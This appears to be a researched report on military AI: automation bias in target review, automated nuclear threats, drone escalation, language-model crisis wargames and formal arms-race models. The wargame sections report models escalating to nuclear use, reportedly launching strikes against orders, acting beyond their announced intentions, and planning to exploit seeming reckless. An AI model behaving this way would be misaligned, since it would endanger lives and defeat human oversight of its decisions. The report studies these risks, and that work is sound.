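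Training is the obvious explanation for the difference, since all cadets learn about AI and military decision-making, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it was the cause. People were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. They also took the survey about three years after the civilians, when many more people had used chatbots. The exact rate at which cadets followed wrong advice is uncertain, because they did so only 20 times in the rounds analysed.

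### From a short survey to a long shift

Participants in both studies had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first. People are probably more willing to defend an answer they have already given than to form one that contradicts the machine's, so the experiments may underestimate automation bias on the job.

The survey also took the typical cadet only 12 minutes. One officer reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name when using Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick reviews were probably wrong. At that pace, a reviewer would get through 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. By the end, the reviewer would be tired and might have seen hundreds of good nominations in a row. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people stop checking under these conditions.

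Participants' mistakes could not kill anyone, and it is hard to say how real stakes would change the results. According to Horowitz and Kahn, earlier research suggests that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. But a reviewer in a war also has a commander waiting for targets, which would encourage more trust. Senior leaders also decide in groups. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) imagine an AI adviser at a meeting of the US National Security Council and expect AI to affect groupthink as well as the speed of decisions, but a survey of individuals can't measure effects on groupthink.

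The best evidence about what changes people's behaviour concerns what they know about the system. Horowitz and Kahn assigned the descriptions of testing at random, so the descriptions caused the differences in how often participants switched their answers. An army could therefore influence how much its reviewers rely on software by telling them how well the software did in tests, preferably tests run in conditions like the ones they face.

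A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias make users think critically about the machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A short introductory course might also backfire, because in the nine-country experiment people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most.

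The army could make analysts think by hiding the software's answer until they have entered their own, but that would lose much of the time the software was bought to save. Slipping known errors into the queue of nominations would take less time, and the army would learn what share of mistakes its reviewers catch.

Better training would not help if the army didn't want its reviewers to disagree with the software. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures can require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Staff who followed those procedures would leave command decisions to the software even if none of them had automation bias.

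### Threats that a computer would carry out

In the experiments so far, it was bad if a machine overrode human judgement, but a leader who wants to frighten an enemy might see it as an advantage. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. The threat might be more believable if a computer would carry it out automatically. Nuclear strategists compare this to a game of chicken in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve.

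Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this with an imaginary crisis in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

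The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the British public. Respondents who read about the automated system thought a Russian launch after a NATO attack was 12.3 percentage points more likely than other respondents did. Among those who read about it, 20% strongly opposed attacking, compared with 10.9% of the others. But 42 to 47% still supported an attack, depending on which version they read.

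A February 2024 survey of about 1,060 people left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable. They were also somewhat less willing to attack, but that difference could be due to chance.

Schwartz and Horowitz then gave both versions, in random order, to 117 British members of parliament. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support an attack when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of a launch at about 39% in both versions, so the automated threat deterred them more without seeming more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down from it would be easier to explain to voters. Seeing both versions might also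 have let the MPs guess what the experiment was about, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this rarely distorts results much.

| Sample | Automated threat more credible? | Less support for attacking? | More fear of an accidental launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
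| 117 MPs | No | Yes, by about 9 points | No |

A leader who believed these results would have some reason to automate. In the first survey, automation did not significantly increase support for military spending, so it seemed to do the threatening country little long-term harm. Even the public's fear of an accidental launch could help the leader, because it gives the other side another reason to back down.

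The incentive is probably weaker than the nine-point fall in MPs' support implies, however, because the chance that NATO fights may not fall by as much. The experiment also assumed that the enemy would believe the system was on, and convincing the enemy of this is the hardest part. A leader might secretly keep a way to switch it off, and could hardly prove otherwise without showing foreign inspectors the software that controls his nuclear weapons. If both sides automated, neither could back down, and the advantage of being unable to do so would disappear.

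A capability ceiling would not remove this incentive. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Dead Hand. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, then checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Replacing that officer with a computer would not take an advanced model. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter an attack on Washington.

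A rule on use would address the danger more directly. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Russia has not.

### When the aircraft has no crew

Using uncrewed weapons may also calm a crisis. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

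Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, compared responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft in an experiment with 28 people who had military experience. He divided them into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan the American response to a fictional incident, in which the country of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an ally of the United States. Both countries were fictional. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a similar aircraft with a crew of four, all of whom died.

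All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, the chance of this split would be 1 in 35, which is fairly strong evidence from such a small experiment.

The discussions suggest why the responses differed. In a team that lost a crew, an army colonel announced, "The gloves are off." Teams that lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one participant concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." These teams still worried about looking weak, so they proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

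Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot had been rescued. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a person as more serious whether or not the person dies.

The wargames ended after one decision, and the players knew that nobody would really be bombed. The players were also military planners, and politicians might worry more about public opinion. Lin-Greenberg does not claim that restraint would continue after repeated losses.

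Restraint after each loss may also lead to more incidents. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. According to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, he also argues that leaders use force more readily when their own people are not in danger, which makes conflicts more frequent but generally less intense.

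Whether the total risk falls depends on how much more often states fly drones than they would fly crewed aircraft. Suppose a country flies one crewed mission a month near a rival, each mission has a 2% chance of being shot down, and half of those losses lead to airstrikes. The expected number of airstrikes is 0.01 a month. If the country instead flies ten drone missions a month and the rival shoots down 4% of them, it loses an average of 0.4 drones a month. The risk of airstrikes is lower only if fewer than one in 40 drone losses leads to them. The restraint of four teams isn't enough to show that the real rate is that low.

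A drone can also provoke the country it enters. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* describes a 2018 incident in which Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace and then struck 12 related targets in Syria. Iran had lost only a drone, but Israel was responding to the intrusion, and one of its crewed aircraft crashed at the end of the mission.

These findings provide little evidence about what happens when an autonomous weapon kills people by mistake. The Predator in the wargame was unarmed, and the drone teams stayed calm largely because they had no deaths to avenge. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, address the question more directly with survey experiments on American national security practitioners. According to the Cato Institute, they found that the use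 of AI by either side significantly affected decisions in a crisis. A government whose citizens had died might accept that a machine had malfunctioned, but it might equally blame the state that had let the machine fire without human approval, or suspect that the malfunction was an excuse.

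## Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also run wargames with language models as the players, to see what the models would do if people put them in command or followed their advice. None of these models is a superintelligence, and the oldest are well below a human expert. If models would behave in a real headquarters much as they do in these games, then systems allowed under a human-level limit can also pose the danger.

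### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran 14-day simulations of eight invented nations, all controlled by copies of the same model. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, ten times each in three scenarios. No model's score fell significantly over the two weeks, and every model built up its nations' armed forces. In the scenario that began without a conflict, the average score of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rose from 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up only 0.21% of its actions, but this came to 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation across the eight nations.

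In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a crisis game in 48 teams, and had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. In the game, an American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and a new AI weapon misfires and kills some of the boats' crew. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated players hardly disagreed with each other, and describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

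Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models respond in their own words to a version of the same crisis. They collected 20 answers to the same question and scored how much each pair differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gives a score of about 0.08 and changing the meaning gives about 0.37, so they treated 0.25 or more as a difference in substance. All five models gave advice that differed in substance from one answer to the next. For most of them, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than asking the same question again.

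### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear warheads (1,944 against 347), while Beta has the larger army. A turn goes like this:

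1. Each model assesses the situation, including how honest its opponent has been.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It announces what it intends to do (the signal) and separately chooses what it will do (the action).
4. The program reveals both actions at once and gives territory to the side that escalated further, in proportion to the gap.
5. Any action at or above a nuclear warning has a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, which moves it one to three steps up the scale. The opponent sees the result but doesn't learn that it was an accident.

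The 30 possible actions run from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The program assigns each action a number between −95 and 1000, but the models see only descriptions. A large enough lead in territory wins the game.

| Model | Games at or above "limited nuclear use" (450) | Games with a threat to destroy cities, or worse (850) | Games with all-out nuclear war (1000) | Average action, no deadline | Average action, with deadline |
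|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 78 | 200 |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games (20 of 21). That figure seems to count every action numbered 450 or more, including threats to destroy cities, which are numbered above 450 but involve no detonation. He mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Even if each threat came in a different game and no nuclear weapon was later used in any of them, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would still have involved nuclear use.

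All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. It had described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

Accidents were common because of the tournament's rules. If each side takes ten actions that each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%, which is close to the 86% of games in which Payne found at least one. The tournament therefore can't be used to estimate how often real accidents would happen, but it does show how models respond to them. In some games, a model that had escalated by accident planned to take advantage of looking reckless. Gemini, for example, wrote that it would use this impression to keep the territory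 it had gained.

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, it went further than announced 70% of the time, and its opponents never adjusted to this. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

### Deadlines and concessions

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when the game had a deadline. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 330 tries. GPT-5.2 also won six of the eight games with a deadline, whereas it lost all four games it played against other models without one. The other two models' average actions hardly changed.

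The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, and some of these strongly encouraged a nuclear attack. In one, the players read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He still credits the deadline, because GPT-5.2 behaved similarly across the scenarios that had one.

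A game about mining rights supports him, since nobody's survival was at stake. The side with more territory after turn 15 would win the whole concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", and won with a tactical nuclear strike.

But this was a sensible move in a game that ended before anyone could retaliate. Real leaders have deadlines too, but they also face the consequences afterward. Half the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit, so this flaw could have affected many results. Payne could test for it by continuing each game for an unknown number of turns after the deadline.

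No model made a concession in about 650 choices, although eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times.

The rules probably also explain some of this. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory at once, and the models could see the results of earlier turns. The game program took territory from the more restrained side, so GPT-5.2's losses in the games without deadlines are weak evidence that restraint invites attack in real life.

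The rules didn't force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a game without a deadline, neither side went beyond a nuclear warning in 40 turns. When Claude played itself, it used nuclear weapons on turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. The two games used different scenarios, but the program rewarded escalation in both, so much of the difference probably came from the models.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

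Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models short questions many times instead of running long games. The researchers, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country has to decide and adding sentences about the danger. Eight American and Chinese models answered each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

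In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

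All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model gave its most common answer 84% of the time on every question, all five answers would agree about 42% of the time (0.84<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.42). An officer who asked once would then get something other than the model's usual advice about one time in six. On 24% of the questions, some of a model's answers recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one.

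Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when North Korea had to decide, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. For example, a quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But an army that used such a model to play the enemy in wargames would see North Korea make nuclear threats much more often than the model would advise the United States to, and might plan for that.

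Alarming language had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added a sentence saying that the country's survival was in danger and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, the two sentences increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and it looks much more dangerous in Payne's. One reason is that Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and each turn was another chance to use a nuclear weapon. A model with a 2% chance of using one on each turn would do so at least once in 28% of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2 did so in 64% of its games, so the number of turns can't account for the whole gap. The rest probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and an opponent that kept escalating. Alarming language had little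 effect on GPT-5.2 in the benchmark, which suggests that the wording of Payne's scenarios was not the main cause.

### Whether stronger models escalate less

A ceiling on capability would help if more capable models were more aggressive in a crisis, but it could keep armies using the more dangerous models if more capable ones were calmer. Several experiments tested weaker and stronger models on the same scenarios.

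| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Average escalation scores of 20.9 and 9.8 in the scenario without a conflict |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three newer models | GPT-4 the least consistent; Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small GPT-4o mini the most |
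| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models from 2025 and 2026 | No obvious link between ability and nuclear options |

In the two studies that measured escalation, GPT-4 escalated less than the weaker GPT-3.5. But this compares only two models from one company, and the newer models don't show the same trend. In the benchmark, ERNIE chose nuclear options least often, although it is older than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini had the highest rate of recommending no escalation, but also the highest rate of recommending nuclear use.

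Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models newer than Rivera's. The models included o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic actions, and models launched nuclear strikes against orders.

Differences in training seem to matter more than ability. Rivera and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear attacks made up 7.1% of the base model's actions, compared with none for the finished GPT-4. The base model's explanation for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." It is also worse at following instructions, so some of its attacks may reflect confusion.

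Payne suspects that similar training made GPT-5.2 cautious in games without deadlines, though he can't prove this without access to OpenAI's records. If he is right, the training raised the pressure needed to make the model escalate but did not rule escalation out.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of ability, because the models also differ in their data and training. A better test would run several sizes of model from one developer, all with the same safety training, through the same scenarios. Escalation does not seem to require great ability, since GPT-3.5 escalated, but without such a test it remains unclear whether escalation rises or falls as models approach the level of human experts.

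Safety training usually takes far less computation than training a large model from scratch, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would probably allow an army to make its existing models either more or less cautious. Rivera and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers' safety training is easy to undo.

### From a game to a headquarters

There is good reason to doubt that a model would behave in a real headquarters as it does in a game, because in most of the games it plays a part that someone has written. Payne told the models that Beta's leader was unpredictable and risk-tolerant, so it isn't surprising that a model playing him wrote about the value of unpredictability. But some of the behaviour came from the models themselves, since each played both countries and their styles differed under the same instructions.

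An army would also assign its model a role. Rivera and colleagues expect real users to give a model goals and a history of the conflict, much as they did. An army could tell the model to avoid escalation above all else, but GPT-3.5's response to the president's priorities suggests that the army should test such an instruction before relying on it.

Fixed lists of options can make models look more hostile than they are. In the benchmark's arms control scenarios, where models could only agree or refuse to cooperate, GLM refused in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%. When the researchers repeated a few of these questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

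The escalation results were more robust. Models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 answers, and the alternatives they proposed mostly resembled options on the list. Shrivastava and colleagues gave their models no list and still got inconsistent advice, so fixed options don't explain the inconsistency.

Rivera's evidence on arms races has a similar weakness. The nations increased their military strength in every scenario, although disarming would have improved their political stability and influence abroad. But some had instructions to overturn the existing order, which gave their neighbours reason to arm against them. The experiment shows that models, like governments, will join an arms race in a setting that encourages one.

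The models also had no staff or institutions around them. In Payne's games, one model does the work of the president, the intelligence service and the generals, and the program carries out its choice immediately. A real order passes through people who can question it, delay it or ask for more information. President Kennedy's advisers talked for 43 hours in recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. Adding more models would not necessarily provide the same check, since the simulated teams in Lamparth's study discussed the crisis in what the researchers called "a farcical harmony".

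Most of these crises also have no agreed right answer. Lamparth and colleagues designed their game to have no best move, and Jensen and colleagues did not have experts answer their questions for comparison. A model that threatens nuclear war in 20% of its answers may be reckless, or it may be doing what a general staff would do. Only Lamparth's study compares models with people, and its models are old. Inconsistency between repeated answers is easier to judge. If a model recommends a nuclear threat on one try and restraint on the next in the same crisis, at least one answer is probably bad advice.

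### Advisers that don't decide

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of those decisions. Jensen and colleagues argue that the experiments are still relevant, because a model that helps write the assessments and options leaders see can influence decisions it doesn't make.

Suppose that in a crisis a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five officers each ask it for advice, the chance that at least one gets this recommendation is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. The threat will then probably be among the options they discuss, even though the model usually recommends something else. A leader who tends to choose the middle of three options may choose something harsher if the most extreme option is a nuclear threat instead of a blockade. But planners have always drawn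 up extreme options, and leaders nearly always reject them.

A model's assessment of the enemy may matter more than its recommendations, and the assessment can be checked afterward. Payne compared each prediction with what the opponent did next. On average, Claude's predictions were nearly unbiased, while GPT-5.2's underestimated opponents' aggression by 43 points on his scale and Gemini's overestimated it by 55. Each model also underestimated aggression by 200 points or more in 6 to 11% of its predictions. In two games, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs just before GPT-5.2 escalated.

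An adviser that overestimates the enemy's aggression gives a government reasons to arm and perhaps to strike first, while underestimating it leaves the government open to surprise. Human analysts make both mistakes too. These predictions were about other language models, and a human leader may be easier or harder to predict.

The effect of such advice on decisions depends on how much people rely on it, and none of these experiments had people make decisions with a model's advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that leaders would come to approve a model's proposals with little thought, which would amount to automated command. Researchers could use Lamparth's game to measure how much a model's advice changes decisions. They could give half of the expert teams a model's assessment and list of options, leave the other half to work alone, and compare how often each group fired on the boats.

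## What formal models say about arms races and accidental escalation

In the simulated crises, it was hard to tell how much of the language models' behaviour came from the rules of the game. A formal model's results follow entirely from a few stated assumptions, so anyone can change one assumption and see how much the results depend on it. Formal models help identify which parts of an arms race a capability ceiling would affect, but they are a poor guide to how fast real states arm or how often wars start by accident.

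### Racing at the expense of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

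A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its level slightly. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If that value is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

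In one of the other two versions, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, every team knows every team's capability. The table shows the results of the formulas for all three versions, using example values.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
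| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A ceiling would probably help most by lowering enmity. If a rival can't build anything that would let it dominate the world, other states have less reason to fear its success or take risks to prevent it.

In this model, knowing more about capabilities can lead teams to cut safety. A team that knows it is weak does so to have a chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does so to stay ahead. This is a weak argument against the inspections and exchanges of information in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because the teams in the model choose only once and can't make an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and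 hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. States under a treaty are closer to these firms, since each would slow down only if it could see that the other had.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing can go on forever when the shared risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. A ban on superhuman systems would remove the systems most likely to cause a shared catastrophe, so it could leave a military competition that neither side finds dangerous enough to stop.

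People in experiments behave roughly like the weaker teams in Armstrong's model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A few simple conditional strategies could reproduce this behaviour. The game was stylised, so it is only modest evidence about governments.

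Real armed forces cut safety to save time, though not always because of a rival. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, a kind of pressure that a treaty with China would not remove.

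### How much each side spends

Armstrong's race ends when somebody wins, but most military competition has no fixed end. The survey *Economics of Conflict* sets out a simpler model of such competition, in which two sides spend money on arms to win a prize worth V. Each side's chance of winning is its share of all the arms, which for the first side is G<sub>1</sub>/(G<sub>1</sub> + G<sub>2</sub>), and each side pays for its arms whether it wins or loses.

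One more unit of arms raises the first side's chance of winning by about G<sub>2</sub>/(G<sub>1</sub> + G<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>. The side keeps buying until this increase times the value of the prize, V, equals the unit's cost of 1. The two sides are identical, so both buy the same amount, G. This gives V/(4G) = 1, so each side spends a quarter of the prize's value.

When two sides compete for a prize worth 100, each spends 25 on arms and can expect to win 50, for a net gain of 25. Neither side benefits from changing its spending alone, since spending 20 or 30 would leave it with slightly less than 25. If both disarmed, each could expect 50, but either could then win everything with a single rifle. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that economists pay too little attention to costs of this kind, which consume half the prize in this example.

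Now suppose that 80 of the 100 was the value of dominating the world with superintelligence, and a ceiling puts that out of reach. The remaining prize is 20, so each side spends 5. The ceiling cuts arms spending by 80%, but both sides still arm against each other.

Whether any spending remains depends on how arms affect the chance of winning. In another common version of the model, only the difference between the two sides' arms matters, so one rifle against none gives almost no advantage. If the first unit of arms costs 1 and raises a side's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, it is worth 2.5 when the prize is 100 but only 0.5 when the prize is 20. Both sides would then arm for the large prize and neither for the small one. *Economics of Conflict* notes that nobody seems to have estimated from data how arms translate into victory, so theory alone can't show which version is closer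 to the truth.

Spending also depends on how much luck affects the outcome of a war. In the first version, if luck matters enough to halve the effect of a proportional advantage in arms, each side spends an eighth of the prize instead of a quarter. Better targeting software might reduce the role of luck, which would raise spending even if the prize stayed the same.

### From better weapons to more weapons

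A ceiling on how good software can be does not limit how many weapons use it. Suppose a unit of money spent on better software adds twice as much strength as a unit spent on more drones, and the prize is still 100. Each side puts all 25 into software. If a treaty then caps software spending at 5, each side buys drones until another one is no longer worth its price, which happens when it has spent 15 on them. Each side's total spending falls only from 25 to 20, although its software spending falls by four-fifths.

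This happens because drones can replace software. If an army needs both, for example because its strength is the square root of the product of software and drone spending, it spends 12.5 on each before the treaty and still spends 12.5 on drones afterward, so the cap doesn't move any effort into quantity.

Real weapons are somewhere in between. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 assessment by the research organisation RAND that buying weapons in large numbers may become better value as uncrewed ones get cheaper and more capable, which would favour states with big industries. RAND also expects sophisticated weapons to keep a role.

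In the example where drones can replace software, each side spends 20 if the ceiling caps software but leaves the prize at 100, and only 5 if the ceiling also shrinks the prize to 20. The effect of a ceiling on an arms race therefore depends heavily on what the rivals are competing for.

### Ambition or insecurity

On one view, states race because they want a decisive lead or fear that another state will get one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a decisive lead as an advantage large enough to dominate the world. It doesn't count competition without that goal as a race, just as there is no race for national income. If no AI could give a decisive lead, a state that fell behind would lose something but could catch up later.

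Some politicians talk this way. Lawfare quotes US Vice President JD Vance as worrying that a pause could leave America "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

A ceiling would ease such fears only if both sides trusted it, because a side that cheated could still win the large prize. Suppose one side secretly competes for the old prize of 100 while its rival spends 5. Its best choice would be to spend about 17, which would give it a 78% chance of winning. For the ceiling to shrink the prize, inspections have to convince each side that the other can't do this.

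Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build human-level AI would gain a decisive lead. That state might need to be far ahead of its rivals, which could steal the model or copy much of its ability by training on its answers. But a government that wrongly expects to be dominated if it loses the race will race anyway.

The other view is that states arm out of ordinary insecurity. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Scharre thinks this describes military AI better than "arms race" does. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which both sides' military spending grows by more than 10% a year, compared with 4 to 5% normally. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview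 with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", won by the organisation that makes the best use of the technology.

CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* also questions the label "arms race", pointing out that the leading AI companies don't build weapons and that carefully chosen statistics can support almost any story about who is ahead.

Scharre's spending test is convincing on whether to call the competition an arms race, but less so on how dangerous it is. The test measures whole defence budgets, so it would miss a race in cheap weapons such as the drones used in Ukraine. Scharre agrees that the competition is dangerous whatever it is called. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he worries that states will automate command to keep up with each other's speed, and he adds that nobody may gain from doing so. This insecurity would continue under a ban on superhuman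 systems, because an enemy's faster drones would still be a threat.

Smaller wars also increase military spending. According to Kempkey and colleagues, when drones proved decisive in Ukraine, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous weapons, defences against drones and AI for command. In the spending model, such a war gives other states better information about what works, so they rely less on luck and spend more.

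Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure that this demand makes a great-power war more likely. States may simply be modernising in parallel, and cheap drones have helped defenders by making massed tank attacks ruinously expensive. In the spending model, if equal forces give the defender an 80% chance of keeping the prize, each side spends 16 instead of 25. Drones that mainly help defenders could therefore reduce spending on both sides, though nobody knows whether the next generation will help defenders too.

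The two views probably apply to different military programs. Fear of a decisive lead is a good explanation for a government project to build human-level AI, but a poor one for buying thousands of small attack drones. A ceiling on AI capabilities would do much more to limit the AI project than the drone purchases.

### The fear of being struck first

A crisis can turn into war even when neither side wants one. A country may strike because it fears its rival is about to, and the rival may be about to strike only because it fears the same thing. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

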